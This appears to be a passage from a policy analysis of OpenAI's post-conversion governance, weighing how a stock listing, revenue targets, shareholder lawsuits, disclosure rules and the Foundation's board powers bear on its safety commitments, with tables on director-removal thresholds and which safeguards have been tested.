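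The verdict gave OpenAI a clearer path to a listing but, according to Fortune (2026), the jury did not rule on whether the company had broken its promises. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reports, but the judge suggested that he would struggle because whether he missed the deadline is a question of fact. His case concerns OpenAI's earlier conduct. The two attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing the 2025 agreements.

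### What a listing would change

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's power to appoint directors, because new investors would not receive Class N shares. The California agreement still allows the Foundation's board to give up its Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to reduce its Class N rights in any material way. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, but the agreement doesn't include a veto. In September the campaigners asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive an IPO.

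Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation's ordinary shares make such a vote harder to win, but less so each time OpenAI issues new shares. The 26% figure for the Foundation's stake dates from October 2025 and is probably out of date. If March's $852 billion valuation included the $122 billion OpenAI had just raised, and all of that money bought new shares, the stake fell to about 22%. This fits the campaigners' September estimate that the stake was worth close to $200 billion.

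The table shows how much support a removal would need if every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed it.

| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% | about 90% |
| 22% | about 85% |
| 15% | about 78% |
| 10% | about 74% |

Even at 10%, shareholders would need to be nearly united to remove a director for being too cautious. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, so shareholders could not install a more commercial director themselves.

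Investors and employees can add to the pressure on the board by leaving. The nonprofit's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned after nearly all the staff threatened to quit. After a listing, employees would see the value of their shares change daily. A board that halted an important release might face a falling share price and angry staff at the same time.

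A listed company must publish quarterly results and audited annual accounts, describe its main risks, and disclose deals in which its directors or executives have a personal interest. The last requirement matters at OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before the IPO.

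These duties exist to inform investors, so OpenAI would have to disclose a safety problem large enough to matter to them but could usually keep quiet about a near miss. OpenAI promised California an annual public report on its mission, which could fill part of this gap. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it when the campaigners checked in September.

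**Lawsuits.** Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue OpenAI's directors for failing to balance its mission against profit, so users can't. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company, which is worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Once a company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

A listing would therefore let thousands of investors, rather than a few very large ones, bring such a case. Some might argue the directors had neglected the mission, but others could argue they had neglected profit, and most people with $2 million of OpenAI shares will have bought them to make money. Shareholders could also sue if OpenAI misled them about a safety incident and the share price later fell, which would give managers a financial reason to be honest about such incidents.

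### Caution and commercial aims in 2026

Brockman has already given way to staff once, over political donations. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. Employees criticised the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. The group expected another $25 million from the couple in 2026.

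In June, Brockman told staff that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Some employees went further in July and said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival group.

Lovely presents this as employees forcing Brockman to back down. They clearly had some influence, although the second gift was already overdue when he wrote to them. But this is only weak evidence about how OpenAI would respond to revenue pressure, because Brockman was giving his own money and could stop without costing the company any sales. Staff who want OpenAI to turn down a large contract would be asking for much more.

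Brockman's push into cybersecurity tests OpenAI's mission commitments more directly. In November, The Information described it as leading to a "showdown" over AI safety. Strict checks on who can buy from Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, help keep its tools away from attackers, but managers who judge the programme by revenue will see the checks only as lost sales.

Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI paused some of its training and testing after the July security incident, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

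### A revenue goal and a limit on AI

On 30 November, three days before the memo, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control.

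A company can seek as much revenue as possible within a limit. A drug company, for example, can set ambitious sales targets and still wait for a regulator to approve its medicines. But the regulator is independent of the company and doesn't lose money when it refuses approval. Altman and Brockman's proposal would need a similarly independent body to decide whether each company's safeguards were adequate. For now, OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee, whose parent organization owns a large part of OpenAI.

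OpenAI's recent results suggest what a limit could cost. Its annualised revenue was about $28 billion at the start of the third quarter, or about $7 billion a quarter, but it took in about $10 billion that quarter. If the new July models accounted for the whole difference, delaying them until October would have cost roughly $3 billion in revenue, and investors would have seen almost no growth just as OpenAI was asking them for more money.

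The cost of waiting depends heavily on whether rivals observe the same limit. If OpenAI waited alone, customers could move to Anthropic or Google and might not come back. OpenAI would mostly earn the same money later if everyone waited, and it might save some because companies would have less reason to race to train the next model. A sceptic could add that a shared limit suits a company that has fallen behind its main rival. Support for a shared limit is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI would do alone, though these motives don't make the proposal insincere.

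In its charter of principles, first published in 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It could lose most of its future revenue by keeping this promise. The California agreement requires the company to publish these principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation and so is not legally binding.

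Whether OpenAI would keep a limit that reduces revenue probably depends on who makes the decision. The committee's members have a duty to disregard revenue and have already requested delays. But if a product manager decides that a change is too small to send to the committee, the memo gives that manager a reason to release it.

### The case that revenue protects the mission

OpenAI's managers can argue that revenue makes its commitments easier to keep. A company that depends on investors to pay its bills has to satisfy them every time it raises money, while one that covers its bills from revenue can delay a model for three months without raising more. Running out of money would also threaten those commitments, because creditors or a buyer could end up with OpenAI's models, and the Foundation's veto over a sale would be worth little if the alternative was bankruptcy.

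This argument is right about profitable companies, but OpenAI is far from profitable. It expects to burn $40 billion in 2027 even if its revenue triples. For at least the next year, higher revenue will mainly help it raise money from investors rather than make it less dependent on them.

Customers also pay for reliability. A bank will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent ignores instructions, and a hospital that has spent a year approving a supplier will scrutinize that supplier after a security failure. Much safety work therefore improves the product, so even a manager who cares only about sales has reason to fund it.

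But customers mainly pay to avoid harm to themselves. The July incident harmed another company, and OpenAI's revenue still grew by almost 50% that quarter, though it might have grown more without the incident. Customers have even less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would affect everyone, since each would receive only a tiny part of the benefit.

A listing would bring more scrutiny too. Analysts would question executives every quarter, and investors who bet against the shares would look for problems that managers had missed or hidden. But outsiders would learn mainly about OpenAI's finances, and would still depend on the company and its regulators for much of what they know about safety.

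Together these arguments make a good case that OpenAI needs substantial revenue, but they don't show that revenue should be the main measure for all staff. A company could earn just as much while judging its safety researchers, and perhaps some product teams, by other measures.

### Which safeguards OpenAI has tested

| Safeguard | Record so far |
|---|---|
| The committee's power to delay a model | The committee has formally requested two delays |
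| Its power to halt a release outright | No publicly known use |
| The Foundation's power to remove directors | No publicly known use since the conversion |
| The directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety | It is in the charter, but no court has ruled on it |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | California is investigating the July incident |
| The promise to stop and help another project | Never used |
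| Limits agreed between AI companies | Only a proposal |

Some of OpenAI's other safeguards are voluntary. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, includes a promise to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of danger. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. Not For Private Gain found that it leaves out the promise to stop and applies largely to models OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally. The second policy's promises are therefore weaker, but OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking them.

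In November OpenAI also began a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Unlike customers and most investors, these assessors can look for problems that have not yet hurt anyone. But they can't stop a release, so the committee or OpenAI's managers would still have to act on a serious warning.
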